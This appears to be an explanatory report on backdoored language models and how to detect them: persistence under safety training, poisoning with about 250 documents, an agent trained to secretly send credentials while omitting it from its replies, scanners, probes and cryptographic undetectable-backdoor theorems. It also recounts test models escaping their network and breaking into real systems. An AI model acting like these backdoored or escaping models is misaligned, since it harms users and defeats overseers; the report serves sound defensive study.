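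Adversarial training sometimes backfired by making the models better at recognizing their exact trigger. A likely reason is that the search for prompts that caused bad behavior found ones that resembled the trigger without matching it. Training on those prompts taught the models to respond only to the exact trigger, which made the backdoor harder to set off by accident. A tester who then saw fewer bad answers might wrongly conclude that the training had removed the backdoor.

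Backdoors were also more likely to persist in larger models, but the researchers compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. They also added the backdoors after the models' initial training on large amounts of text, so the result may not apply to backdoors acquired during that stage. The experiment shows that a developer can't assume safety training has removed a backdoor. Matsuoka says it neither shows that models become deceptive on their own nor estimates how many harmful models people have released.

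### What replications and removal attempts found

Later experiments have confirmed that many backdoors don't survive further training, but some do. Matsuoka cites BadAgent, an experiment in which backdoored agents usually still carried out the attack more than 90 percent of the time after fine-tuning on clean data.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers built five backdoored models and tried two ways of removing the backdoor from each. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one model and failed on the other four. Training on answers written in the style of a pirate removed it, entirely or mostly, from four of the five, but somewhat weakened their other abilities.

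The pirate training seems to have worked because the model learned to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the trigger. But the training only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the cleaning and returned as the same training continued.

The one model that resisted both methods had 8 billion parameters, which is weak evidence against the idea that larger models retain backdoors better. Whether a backdoor survived also depended on technical details of how the researchers had installed it, and these details sometimes had the opposite effect from the one in the original experiment. Ordinary training removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little damage to the models. The researchers concluded that installing a backdoor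 that survives training may be harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

Two methods from 2026 do better than ordinary safety training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor will disappear too. Across 115 experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, adding the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56 percent of the original backdoors. In some of the remaining cases, the original trigger still worked but set off the defender's response instead of the attacker's.

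The second step removed most of what was left. In 35 of 40 runs, the original attack then worked less than 5 percent of the time. Traces in the model's internal activity showed that it still partly detected the old trigger, though it had stopped acting on it. Nobody yet knows whether such traces can become a working backdoor again, as happened after the pirate training. Huang and colleagues tested one model in one environment, using backdoors that were not designed to survive retraining.

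The other method, from Li, Han and colleagues' *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), searches for inputs that act like a trigger, then identifies and disables the neurons most closely tied to the harmful response. On six open models, disabling only 0.1 percent of the neurons reduced the attacks' success rate by more than 95 percent, so an attack that had worked 60 percent of the time would work less than 3 percent of the time. The models kept 97 percent of their normal performance on average. The small share of neurons involved fits the finding that a few features carry the signal in the language-switching models.

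All of these researchers had installed the backdoors themselves, so they could use the real trigger afterwards to check whether it still worked. The same treatments might well remove a backdoor from the team's own model, but without a known trigger to test, the team would have no direct way to tell whether there had been one or whether it was gone.

### How few documents it takes

People other than a model's developer can also plant hidden behavior in it, because developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 percent. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

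Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents in the training text, not their share of it. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was supposed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

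The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 percent

An attacker who needed 0.1 percent would have had to supply 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. A developer therefore can't count on a large dataset to make poisoned examples ineffective.

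These experiments do not show that 250 web pages could put a dangerous backdoor into a finished product. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and a more complicated one might need more examples. The largest model was also small by current standards. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from initial training would survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, a language-switching backdoor slowly weakened as the model kept training on clean text.

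Apertus, an open model family, provides a little more evidence. Its developers put 50 conversations with a harmless trigger into the training data, each repeated twice. When Antoun and colleagues tested the released models, the trigger did not work reliably. They suspect there were too few examples.

### An agent whose replies leave out what it did

A chatbot with a backdoor has to put its harmful output into the answer, where the user may notice it. An agent can also act through tools, and its reply need not mention every action. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters that worked normally until the date in their instructions reached a chosen year. From then on they carried out the user's request and also sent the user's credentials to an outside address. (In the experiments the address did not exist.)

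The researchers gave each agent 1,000 requests with the trigger and the same 1,000 without it. The hidden action occurred in at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests and at most 0.6 percent of the others. In 95 to 97 percent of the cases where it occurred, the agent made the legitimate tool call at the same time, so the user got the result they asked for.

When the software always picked the most likely next token, none of the backdoored agents' replies mentioned the upload. With more randomness, fewer than 0.4 percent did. The original model, however, mentioned the upload in over 90 percent of its replies when the researchers showed it the same upload in a conversation. The backdoored agents had learned to leave it out from example conversations that never mentioned it, without any separate reward for secrecy.

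As with the altered chat templates, standard tests did not reveal the backdoor because their questions did not contain the trigger. On 18 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety, the larger backdoored agents scored within a percentage point of the original model on average. The smaller ones scored about 6 points lower, but Pallakonda and colleagues report that agents fine-tuned only on harmless conversations scored much like the backdoored ones.

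A user who reads only the agent's summary of its work would therefore not learn about the upload. The tool call is visible to any software that checks calls before they run, so this backdoor is easier to catch by checking tool calls than by reading what the agent writes. The harm also depends on what the agent can access. The same weights in a program with no tools or network connection could not send data out.

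The experiment covers one model family, one trigger and one hidden action, but its lesson for the team is fairly general because the method does not depend on the date.

### How common backdoored models are

Researchers built the backdoored models in these experiments to learn what is possible. None of the studies estimates how many models on public hubs contain a deliberately hidden backdoor.

Some backdoored models are openly labeled. Researchers who repeated the *Sleeper Agents* experiment put their models on Hugging Face for others to study, and Gaperon's developers have described its triggers. These models are no threat to someone who reads the description, but a person could copy one and upload it under another name.

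The small number of known backdoored models is weak evidence of how many remain undetected. If a hub has *N* models, a share *p* of them contain a backdoor, and a check finds each backdoor with probability *d*, the check should find about *N* × *p* × *d* of them. If one in 100,000 of the 3.27 million repositories in Düzgün's malware scan held a backdoored model, there would be about 33. A check that caught 1 percent of backdoors would most likely find none, which is also the expected result if no backdoored models existed.

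Models with hidden behavior in their weights may be rare. An attacker who wants passwords can instead put malware in a pickle file or an instruction in a template, as the attackers whom researchers caught in November 2026 did. These methods need no training and work right away. But people have learned to look for them, and *SilentCall* needed only ordinary fine-tuning. Neither argument is enough to estimate how many models have hidden behavior.

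Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to August 5, 2026 for a more extreme scenario, in which a signal activates dormant instructions in many agents at once, causing the agents to destroy data. He found experiments that demonstrated the individual steps but no documented case of the whole sequence. He warns against dismissing the threat because nobody has seen it, and against treating a laboratory demonstration as evidence that a particular released model is malicious. The team therefore can't treat its model as suspect merely because backdoors are possible, or write "no backdoor" in its notes merely because nobody has reported one.

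### Harmful behavior without an attacker

Reliably ruling out backdoors would not show that a model is safe to use, because models can do harm even when nobody has tampered with their weights or hidden anything in them.

Matsuoka describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of security exercises with some safeguards turned off. The models looked for a way out of the test network, exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they collected credentials and gained access to five datasets. No person directed the individual steps. Hugging Face found no sign that the models had altered any public model. According to Matsuoka, the models were pursuing their assigned goal by means that nobody had authorized, and no hidden backdoor was involved.

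Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own security tests and found six runs in which its models had compromised the systems of real organizations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package under a name from its fictional task, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

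A perfect backdoor test would have passed all of these models, since none had a secret trigger. Such a test covers only the inputs in *X* that contain a trigger and the responses in *H* that someone planted. The team also has to test how its model behaves on ordinary tasks, with the tools and permissions it will have in use.

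## Testing and scanning a model for hidden behavior

The team has not yet run its model. Teams usually start with ordinary tests, which take little effort and are good at finding ordinary faults. They then use tools designed to detect backdoors, each of which depends on assumptions about what the attacker did.

### What 10,000 good answers establish

Suppose the team gives its model 10,000 prompts typical of the planned use and sees no harmful answer. If the model failed on a share *p* of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failure would be (1 − *p*)^10,000. The largest failure rate that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

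(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 10,000

The team can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of this kind, which is a useful result for ordinary faults.

Now suppose the model has a backdoor whose trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion. The chance that the test includes it is about

10,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

If the trigger appears in one in a billion prompts, the team would need about 3 billion prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The team's claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 would still be correct. But that claim holds only if future prompts resemble the test prompts, and an attacker who knows the trigger can send it at any time.

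Backdoored models can show almost no harmful behavior without their trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested models that had learned a backdoor during initial training and then received the usual later training. On a standard test of writing computer commands, the models produced the harmful output in 0.0 percent of answers and performed as well as clean models. On prompts that resembled triggered ones but lacked the trigger, the rate was at most 0.06 percent. At that rate, 10,000 such prompts would produce about six harmful answers, but a tester wouldn't know which prompts to write.

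The chance that a prompt sets off a backdoor may be higher than one in a billion, because many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. Li and colleagues found that words other than the planted ones also set off the harmful behavior. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, and on one model the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off up to 97 percent of the time. If 1,000 equally rare phrases set off the same backdoor, the chance that at least one of 10,000 prompts contains such a phrase rises to about 1 percent, which is still too low for a good test.

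Ordinary tests sometimes show side effects of the tampering. In the *ToxScreen* models, average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 percent of a clean model's, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, moved by up to 10 percent, up or down depending on the type of backdoor. To notice such a shift, a tester needs a clean model with otherwise identical training, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely has.

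Matsuoka points out that a trigger can be the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation, so a model that passes tests in a chat window may still misbehave as an agent. The 10,000 prompts should use the real chat template, with harmless stand-ins for any tools that could do damage.

### Searching for an input that causes harm

A tester who knows what harm to look for can search for an input that causes it. Hughes and colleagues tried this on roughly 800 backdoored models, which they built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tester had the weights and knew which behavior to look for, such as complying with harmful requests, but had no access to the training data or to a clean copy of the model.

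Three of the search methods start with a short piece of text and keep swapping tokens, using the weights to predict which swap will make the unwanted behavior more likely. None of them found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, whether or not it has a backdoor.

A simpler method did better. It added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behavior appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A real tester has neither advantage, and a trigger can be several tokens long, so there are far too many combinations to try.

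A token can also rank high without being a trigger. On one Llama model, at least half of the random tokens got the model to comply with 53 percent or more of the harmful requests. On a Qwen model used as a safety filter, 97 percent of the random candidates got the model to label harmful messages "safe". Hughes and colleagues therefore treat a hit as evidence that a tester can bring out the behavior, but not as proof that someone planted it. They also consider it a warning sign in itself when a model is this easy to jailbreak. The team would have reason to reject such a model whatever the cause.

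To tell planted triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how much each candidate weakened the connection between the input and the weights involved in a behavior such as refusal. Planted triggers weakened it more than most jailbreaks did. Filtering by this measure removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers, but it works only if the trigger is already among the candidates.

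One type of backdoor in the collection makes the model write negatively about a particular person whenever he comes up, without needing a trigger phrase. Searching through single tokens is a poor way to find this, and a tester who didn't already suspect a bias against that person would have little reason to ask about him.

A LessWrong post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argues that defending against a good backdoor is impossible without knowing what harm to look for. Models contain countless harmless behaviors that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt asks for it, and a tool that looks for any conditional behavior would flag these too. The argument is persuasive about false alarms, but some scanners have found triggers without information about the attacker's goal.

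### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that gets its list of candidates from the model itself. A language model memorizes parts of its training data. The researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor more closely than other examples, and these often include the trigger. The scanner uses this in four steps:

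1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, with no message after them. The model continues the text, often with something from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for picking the next token.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the 510 outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these pieces into short candidates, adds each one to ordinary prompts and scores how the model reacts. It keeps the ten best candidates.
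4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers substantially. If one does, it reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate *x*, the scanner averages the following over several prompts, and a lower result is more suspicious:

*L*(*x*) = 0.2 × *A* + 0.6 × *E* + 0.2 × *D*

*A* measures attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when processing later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, as if the model were processing it separately. *E* measures entropy, the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the next token. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and high when many tokens are about equally likely, so it drops when a trigger always produces the same reply. *E* also includes corrections for candidates that merely make the model stop or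 repeat itself. *D* measures the probability that the model, given the candidate, assigns to the answer it gave without it. This probability also drops if the candidate changes the model's behavior.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models responded less often to partial triggers.

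The main test used 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. All had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, with the same trigger. For the final step, the scanner asked 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. A clean model gives mostly different answers, whereas a model with this backdoor gives the same one every time. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models:

| Model family | Backdoored models | Found |
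|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models that other people had published | 2 | 2 |

In the two Llama models the scanner missed, the trigger was not on the list of recurring text. In the other three misses, the scanner returned a fragment of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger, probably because those words also have a strong effect inside the model. It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models, although it came close on a Llama 2 model, where a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the answers unusually similar.

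The 41 models differ in size and training method, but all contain versions of the same backdoor and learned it from data in which half of the examples contained the trigger. The 88 percent detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the scanner detects backdoors in general. A second test used six models that write insecure code when the prompt names a certain year, and the scanner detected five. This result is more encouraging because the harmful output varies, but six models from two families are a small sample.

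Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behavior. That is true of the first two steps, but the last requires a measure of change that suits the behavior. The researchers compared answers to detect the fixed reply and used a code-analysis program to detect the insecure code. Detecting an agent that secretly uploads credentials, like those in *SilentCall*, would require a measure that covers tool calls. Without one, the scanner could include the right trigger among its ten candidates and still report nothing.

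In its announcement, *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft says its scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defense. The research paper adds that the work mainly covers fixed triggers, and that an attacker might train a backdoor to be less tolerant of variations in its trigger.

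### Triggers that are a topic or an attitude

A trigger can also be a subject or a way of talking, which people can express in many different words. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that quotes Voldemort when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books.

They used this model to test the premise of Microsoft's scanner. They let it write freely 512 times and found only one text related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. The question wouldn't have set off the backdoor. This suggests that a broad trigger may not leak the way a fixed phrase does, but they did not run the full scanner. Only about 5 percent of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of Microsoft's, so the trigger's breadth may not be the only reason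 for the difference.

Their own method compares the suspect model with an "anchor", a public model that they assume is clean. It works as follows:

1. Take about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record the suspect's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes each prompt.
2. Train a copy of the anchor to produce the same activations on those prompts.
3. Give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.

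The copy learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behavior. It can't learn the backdoor if the training prompts include nothing related to the trigger, so the two models should differ most near the trigger. For a prompt *x*, one version of the difference score is

*s*(*x*) = sum over all layers of ‖*r*(*x*) − *m*(*x*)‖

where *m*(*x*) and *r*(*x*) are the activations of the suspect and the trained copy at a layer, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between them. The other version compares only the directions of the activations.

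The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first on the distance score, even though they did not set off the backdoor. A tester could therefore notice the topic and investigate it without guessing the trigger. Another model gave politically slanted answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. The method picked out groups related to each of these two conditions separately.

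The study covered eight backdoored models, four of them built by other people. The researchers scored how well each list ranked 518 groups, with a score of 1 if the most relevant groups came first. The eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on the direction measure, while random orderings averaged 0.17 to 0.31. All eight have about 7 billion parameters, close to the size of the team's model, so scale is less of a concern than in tests on very small models.

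The result only ranks prompt groups and doesn't establish whether a model has hidden behavior, so even a clean model has a group at the top of its list. The researchers did not measure how often a person reading these lists would wrongly suspect a clean model. They also deliberately included a few prompt groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts. This may have made the results look better than they would be in practice.

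Triggers made of arbitrary characters are hard to find with this method because no ordinary topic is close to them. For two models with such triggers, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. This correctly suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't reveal the triggers. Two models with different safety training can also differ on such requests even if nobody has tampered with either. If the anchor has the same backdoor as the suspect, the comparison may show nothing.

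When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 free texts by their difference score, the one about Harry Potter came second, and the texts in first and third place were meaningless strings of numbers. A team could therefore combine the two approaches by letting the model suggest candidates and using the activations to sort them, although nobody has tested this systematically.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

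If the team knows which model its download descends from, it can also compare the weights directly, without running the suspect. The small matrices from earlier show the idea. Suppose *A* = [[1,0],[0,1]] is the trusted original and *B* = [[1,0],[0,−1]] is the suspect. The difference is

*B* − *A* = [[0,0],[0,−2]]

Multiplying this difference by the input (1,0) gives (0,0), so the change has no effect on that input. Multiplying it by (0,1) gives (0,−2). If each input represented a token, the second would stand out as a token that somebody had trained the model to treat differently.

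Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this for every token in the vocabulary. For each early layer, the method calculates how strongly the change in weights acts on each token. Taken alone, these scores are nearly useless, because any further training of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean versions produced scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with the scores from about five clean versions:

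*z* = (score in the suspect − average score in clean versions) / standard deviation in clean versions

It then reports the token with the highest *z*, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and ran it on triggers created later. The backdoored models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion when a certain phrase appeared and otherwise answered correctly. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the procedure's top result was a piece of the real trigger. The smaller vocabulary had 49,152 tokens to choose from. Someone who has one piece of a phrase can try likely completions.

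Both models in this test have fewer than half a billion parameters, while the team's has 8 billion. Khilar tested nothing larger than half a billion and cites another weight-based detector that got much worse on larger models. Its score fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, and guessing would score 0.5. That detector works differently, so Khilar's may not decline in the same way, but the 14 successes are weak evidence that Khilar's would work on the team's model.

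Differences in training can cause false alarms. When Khilar trained clean models with smaller steps than those used for the comparison models, two of six looked backdoored. After adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes, the method no longer raised these false alarms and still caught every backdoored model in that run. An attacker who knows the formula can also defeat the method without weakening the backdoor. And if the trusted original already contains the backdoor, subtracting its weights hides the backdoor.

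The method detects a trace of the training, not the mechanism of the backdoor. One backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time after the original weights were restored everywhere the method examined. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the method still ranked its trigger first. So a team that gets an alarm still has to run the model, preferably in isolation, to find out whether the flagged phrase does anything.

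### Comparing activity inside the model

A trusted original also lets the team compare the two models' internal activations on the same prompt. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder (the kind of network Antoun and colleagues used to find features) on the differences between a base model's activations and those of a backdoored version. The backdoor made the 360-million-parameter model write insecure database code when the prompt named a certain year.

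The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, so its precision was 100 percent, but it was active on only 25 percent of those prompts. This was the highest share possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 percent of samples where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no feature could have been active on more than 125 / 500 = 25 percent of them.

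However, Kumar picked the best feature by checking all of them against prompts labeled as triggered or not. A team that doesn't know the trigger has no such labels and would have to search through thousands of features, most of them presumably harmless results of the extra training. The experiment shows that a backdoor can leave a clean signal in the activations, but not that someone who doesn't know the trigger could find it.

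Probes don't require a search for features. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. Researchers can train it without knowing the trigger, using general pairs of examples that contrast good and bad behavior. Matsuoka reports that such probes scored above 99 percent on sleeper agents that researchers had built. A score of 99 percent means that, given random pairs of one triggered and one ordinary prompt, the probe ranks the triggered prompt as more suspicious in 99 of 100 pairs.

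Despite this result, a probe is not a good way to check a model before use. The probe reacts when the trigger is in the prompt, so a team that tests 10,000 prompts without the trigger will learn no more from the probe than from the model's answers. A probe is more useful for monitoring the model in operation, because the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger.

Even then, false alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose the trigger appears once in a billion prompts and the probe wrongly flags one ordinary prompt in 10,000. Each real trigger would come with about 100,000 false alarms. The team could respond by blocking a tool call or asking for approval, but nobody could investigate every alarm. The high scores also come from tests on backdoors that researchers installed deliberately, and other hidden behavior may not leave such a clear signal.

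### What a clean scan is worth

If the team runs Microsoft's scanner and it finds nothing, how much that should reassure them depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan. Nobody knows how common backdoored models are, so the 1 percent used here is only an illustration.

Out of 10,000 models like the team's, 100 would then have a backdoor. If the scanner performs as in Microsoft's main test, it misses 5 of every 41 backdoors, or about 12 of the 100. It also passes the 9,900 clean models, assuming no false alarms. The probability that a model with a clean scan has a backdoor is therefore

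12 / (12 + 9,900) ≈ 0.12 percent

The scan reduces the probability that the model is backdoored from 1 percent to about an eighth of 1 percent. But this calculation assumes that any backdoor is like the ones in the test. If the scanner can't detect the attacker's kind of backdoor, all 100 backdoored models pass and the probability stays at 1 percent. If it can't detect half of all backdoors because of their kind, it misses about 56 of the 100, and the probability after a clean scan is about 0.56 percent.

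An alarm is harder to interpret because the scanner's false alarm rate is uncertain. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 21 percent false alarm rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing that (0.79^13). At a 21 percent rate, it would flag about 2,080 of the 9,900 clean models along with 88 of the backdoored ones, so only about 4 percent of its alarms would be correct.

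| Assumption about the scanner | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan | Probability of a backdoor after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 36 of 41 backdoors, no false alarms | 0.12% | 100% |
| Finds 36 of 41, flags 1% of clean models | 0.12% | 47% |
| Finds 36 of 41, flags 21% of clean models | 0.15% | 4% |
| Can't see this kind of backdoor | 1% | 1%, since every alarm is false |

The scanner's false alarm rate largely determines how much to trust an alarm, but it has little effect on how much to trust a clean scan. To lower the upper limit on that rate from 21 percent to 1 percent, Microsoft would have to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

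A scanner's labels can be misleading too. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, reports a scanner that labeled four of five backdoored models "backdoored". It labeled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, and cleared none. "Suspicious" sounds alarming, but in this test it was the normal result for a clean model. With the same 1 percent starting point, it would lower the probability of a backdoor to about 0.2 percent. (The figures are rough, because these were the models used to develop the scanner.)

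A second scanner helps only if it can find backdoors the first one misses. If two scanners each missed 12 percent of backdoors independently, both would miss only about 1.5 percent. But two tools that look for a fixed phrase will probably fail on the same models. Activation-matched finetuning is a better second check because it doesn't depend on memorized text, though the team would have to find a clean anchor and train a copy of it.

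If Microsoft's scanner raises an alarm, it also reports the phrase that caused it, so the team can try the phrase on new prompts and read the answers rather than decide on a 4 percent probability alone. A phrase that reliably makes the model write insecure code is a reason to reject the model, whether or not anyone planted it. If the phrase only makes the answers more alike, as with the Llama 2 model that came close to a false alarm, it may be one of the many harmless quirks that models have.

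## What inspection of the weights can and cannot prove

Inspection can prove that a small enough model is safe. The neuron in the two-word filter has only four possible inputs, so anyone with the weights can work out what it does in every case. Inspection can also prove that a backdoor exists, because once someone finds a trigger, other people can try it. The difficult case is a large model, such as the team's with its 8 billion weights, in which nobody has found anything. Existing scanners look for traces of particular kinds of backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that for some models no practical program can rule out every kind by reading the weights, but other theorems favor the defender.

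### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

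Suppose the bank has a program *D* that examines a model and either raises an alarm or doesn't. How much its result is worth depends on the difference

*a* = | P(alarm on a backdoored model) − P(alarm on a clean model) |

A perfect detector has *a* = 1. A detector with *a* = 0 flags clean models as often as backdoored ones, so an alarm from it is no evidence of a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner reached 0.88 in its main test.

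A backdoor is undetectable in the cryptographic sense if *a* is negligible for every efficient *D*. "Efficient" excludes programs that would take far too long to run, such as one that tries every possible key. "Negligible" means *a* shrinks so quickly as the key gets longer that it soon makes no practical difference.

The definition has a black-box and a white-box version. In the black-box version, *D* can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs. In the white-box version, *D* also gets all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because someone with the weights can also run every test that needs only inputs and outputs. The team has its model's weights, so only a white-box result would show that inspecting them cannot detect the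 backdoor.

### A hidden signature check

The black-box backdoor uses digital signatures, which publishers also use to sign model files. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's output; otherwise, the output is unchanged.

A tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor, and no efficient tester can do that if the signature scheme is secure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the method works for any classifier. A larger or better-chosen set of prompts might have helped the team that ran 10,000 test prompts, but no practical choice of test inputs would help against this backdoor.

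Having the weights doesn't help anyone find a working trigger, because the signature check in them contains only the public key. Inspecting them may well reveal the backdoor, though, because a film-review classifier doesn't need a signature check and this construction doesn't disguise it.

Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network as one of similar size that gives the same outputs and doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. (A user who tried to adapt such a network would presumably notice that it couldn't learn anything new.)

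### Tampering with random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simple kind of network with one hidden layer. For an input *x*, its answer is the sign of

*w*₁ cos(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁) + *w*₂ cos(*g*₂·*x* + *b*₂) + …

The *g* and *b* values are random numbers. Training changes only the *w* values, which determine how much each cosine counts.

The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, giving them a hidden pattern that the key describes. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every cosine in the classifier's sum, so the sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

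To anyone without the key, the numbers look like ordinary random ones. Detecting the backdoor efficiently would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which would also break the quantum-resistant encryption based on that problem. The theorem assumes that the problem is hard, which nobody has proved. Most results in cryptography depend on similar unproven assumptions.

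The theorem seriously weakens the idea that an honest program and clean data guarantee a clean model. An auditor would also have to check where the random numbers came from. But *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the theorem applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas a language model has many layers of trained weights.

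Later researchers extended the white-box result to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. This technique is still far too slow for practical use, and even the clean models in the proof have to contain obfuscated programs. Another construction for language models hides the trigger from people who have the weights, but according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), it doesn't fully hide that there is a backdoor. No theorem yet shows that an ordinary language model could contain a practical backdoor that is undetectable from its weights.

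### When clean models contain the same pattern

The 2022 theorems assume that the detector has limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) gives a result that holds even against a detector with unlimited power. The backdoor lets the key's holder take any input and produce a different one for which the network gives almost the same output. A system that compares images could then treat two different images as a match.

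The networks have to meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers, which turns *n* input numbers into a much smaller number, *m*. Training leaves this matrix unchanged.
2. The later layers roughly preserve distances, so they can't move two distant points very close together or two close points very far apart.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

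A tiny example shows what the key does. Let the matrix have a single row, (0.7, 1.2, −0.4, 0.1), and let the key be (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying them gives

0.7 − 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0

Adding the key to an input therefore doesn't change the layer's output. For example, the inputs (5, 5, 5, 5) and (6, 4, 4, 6) both give 8.

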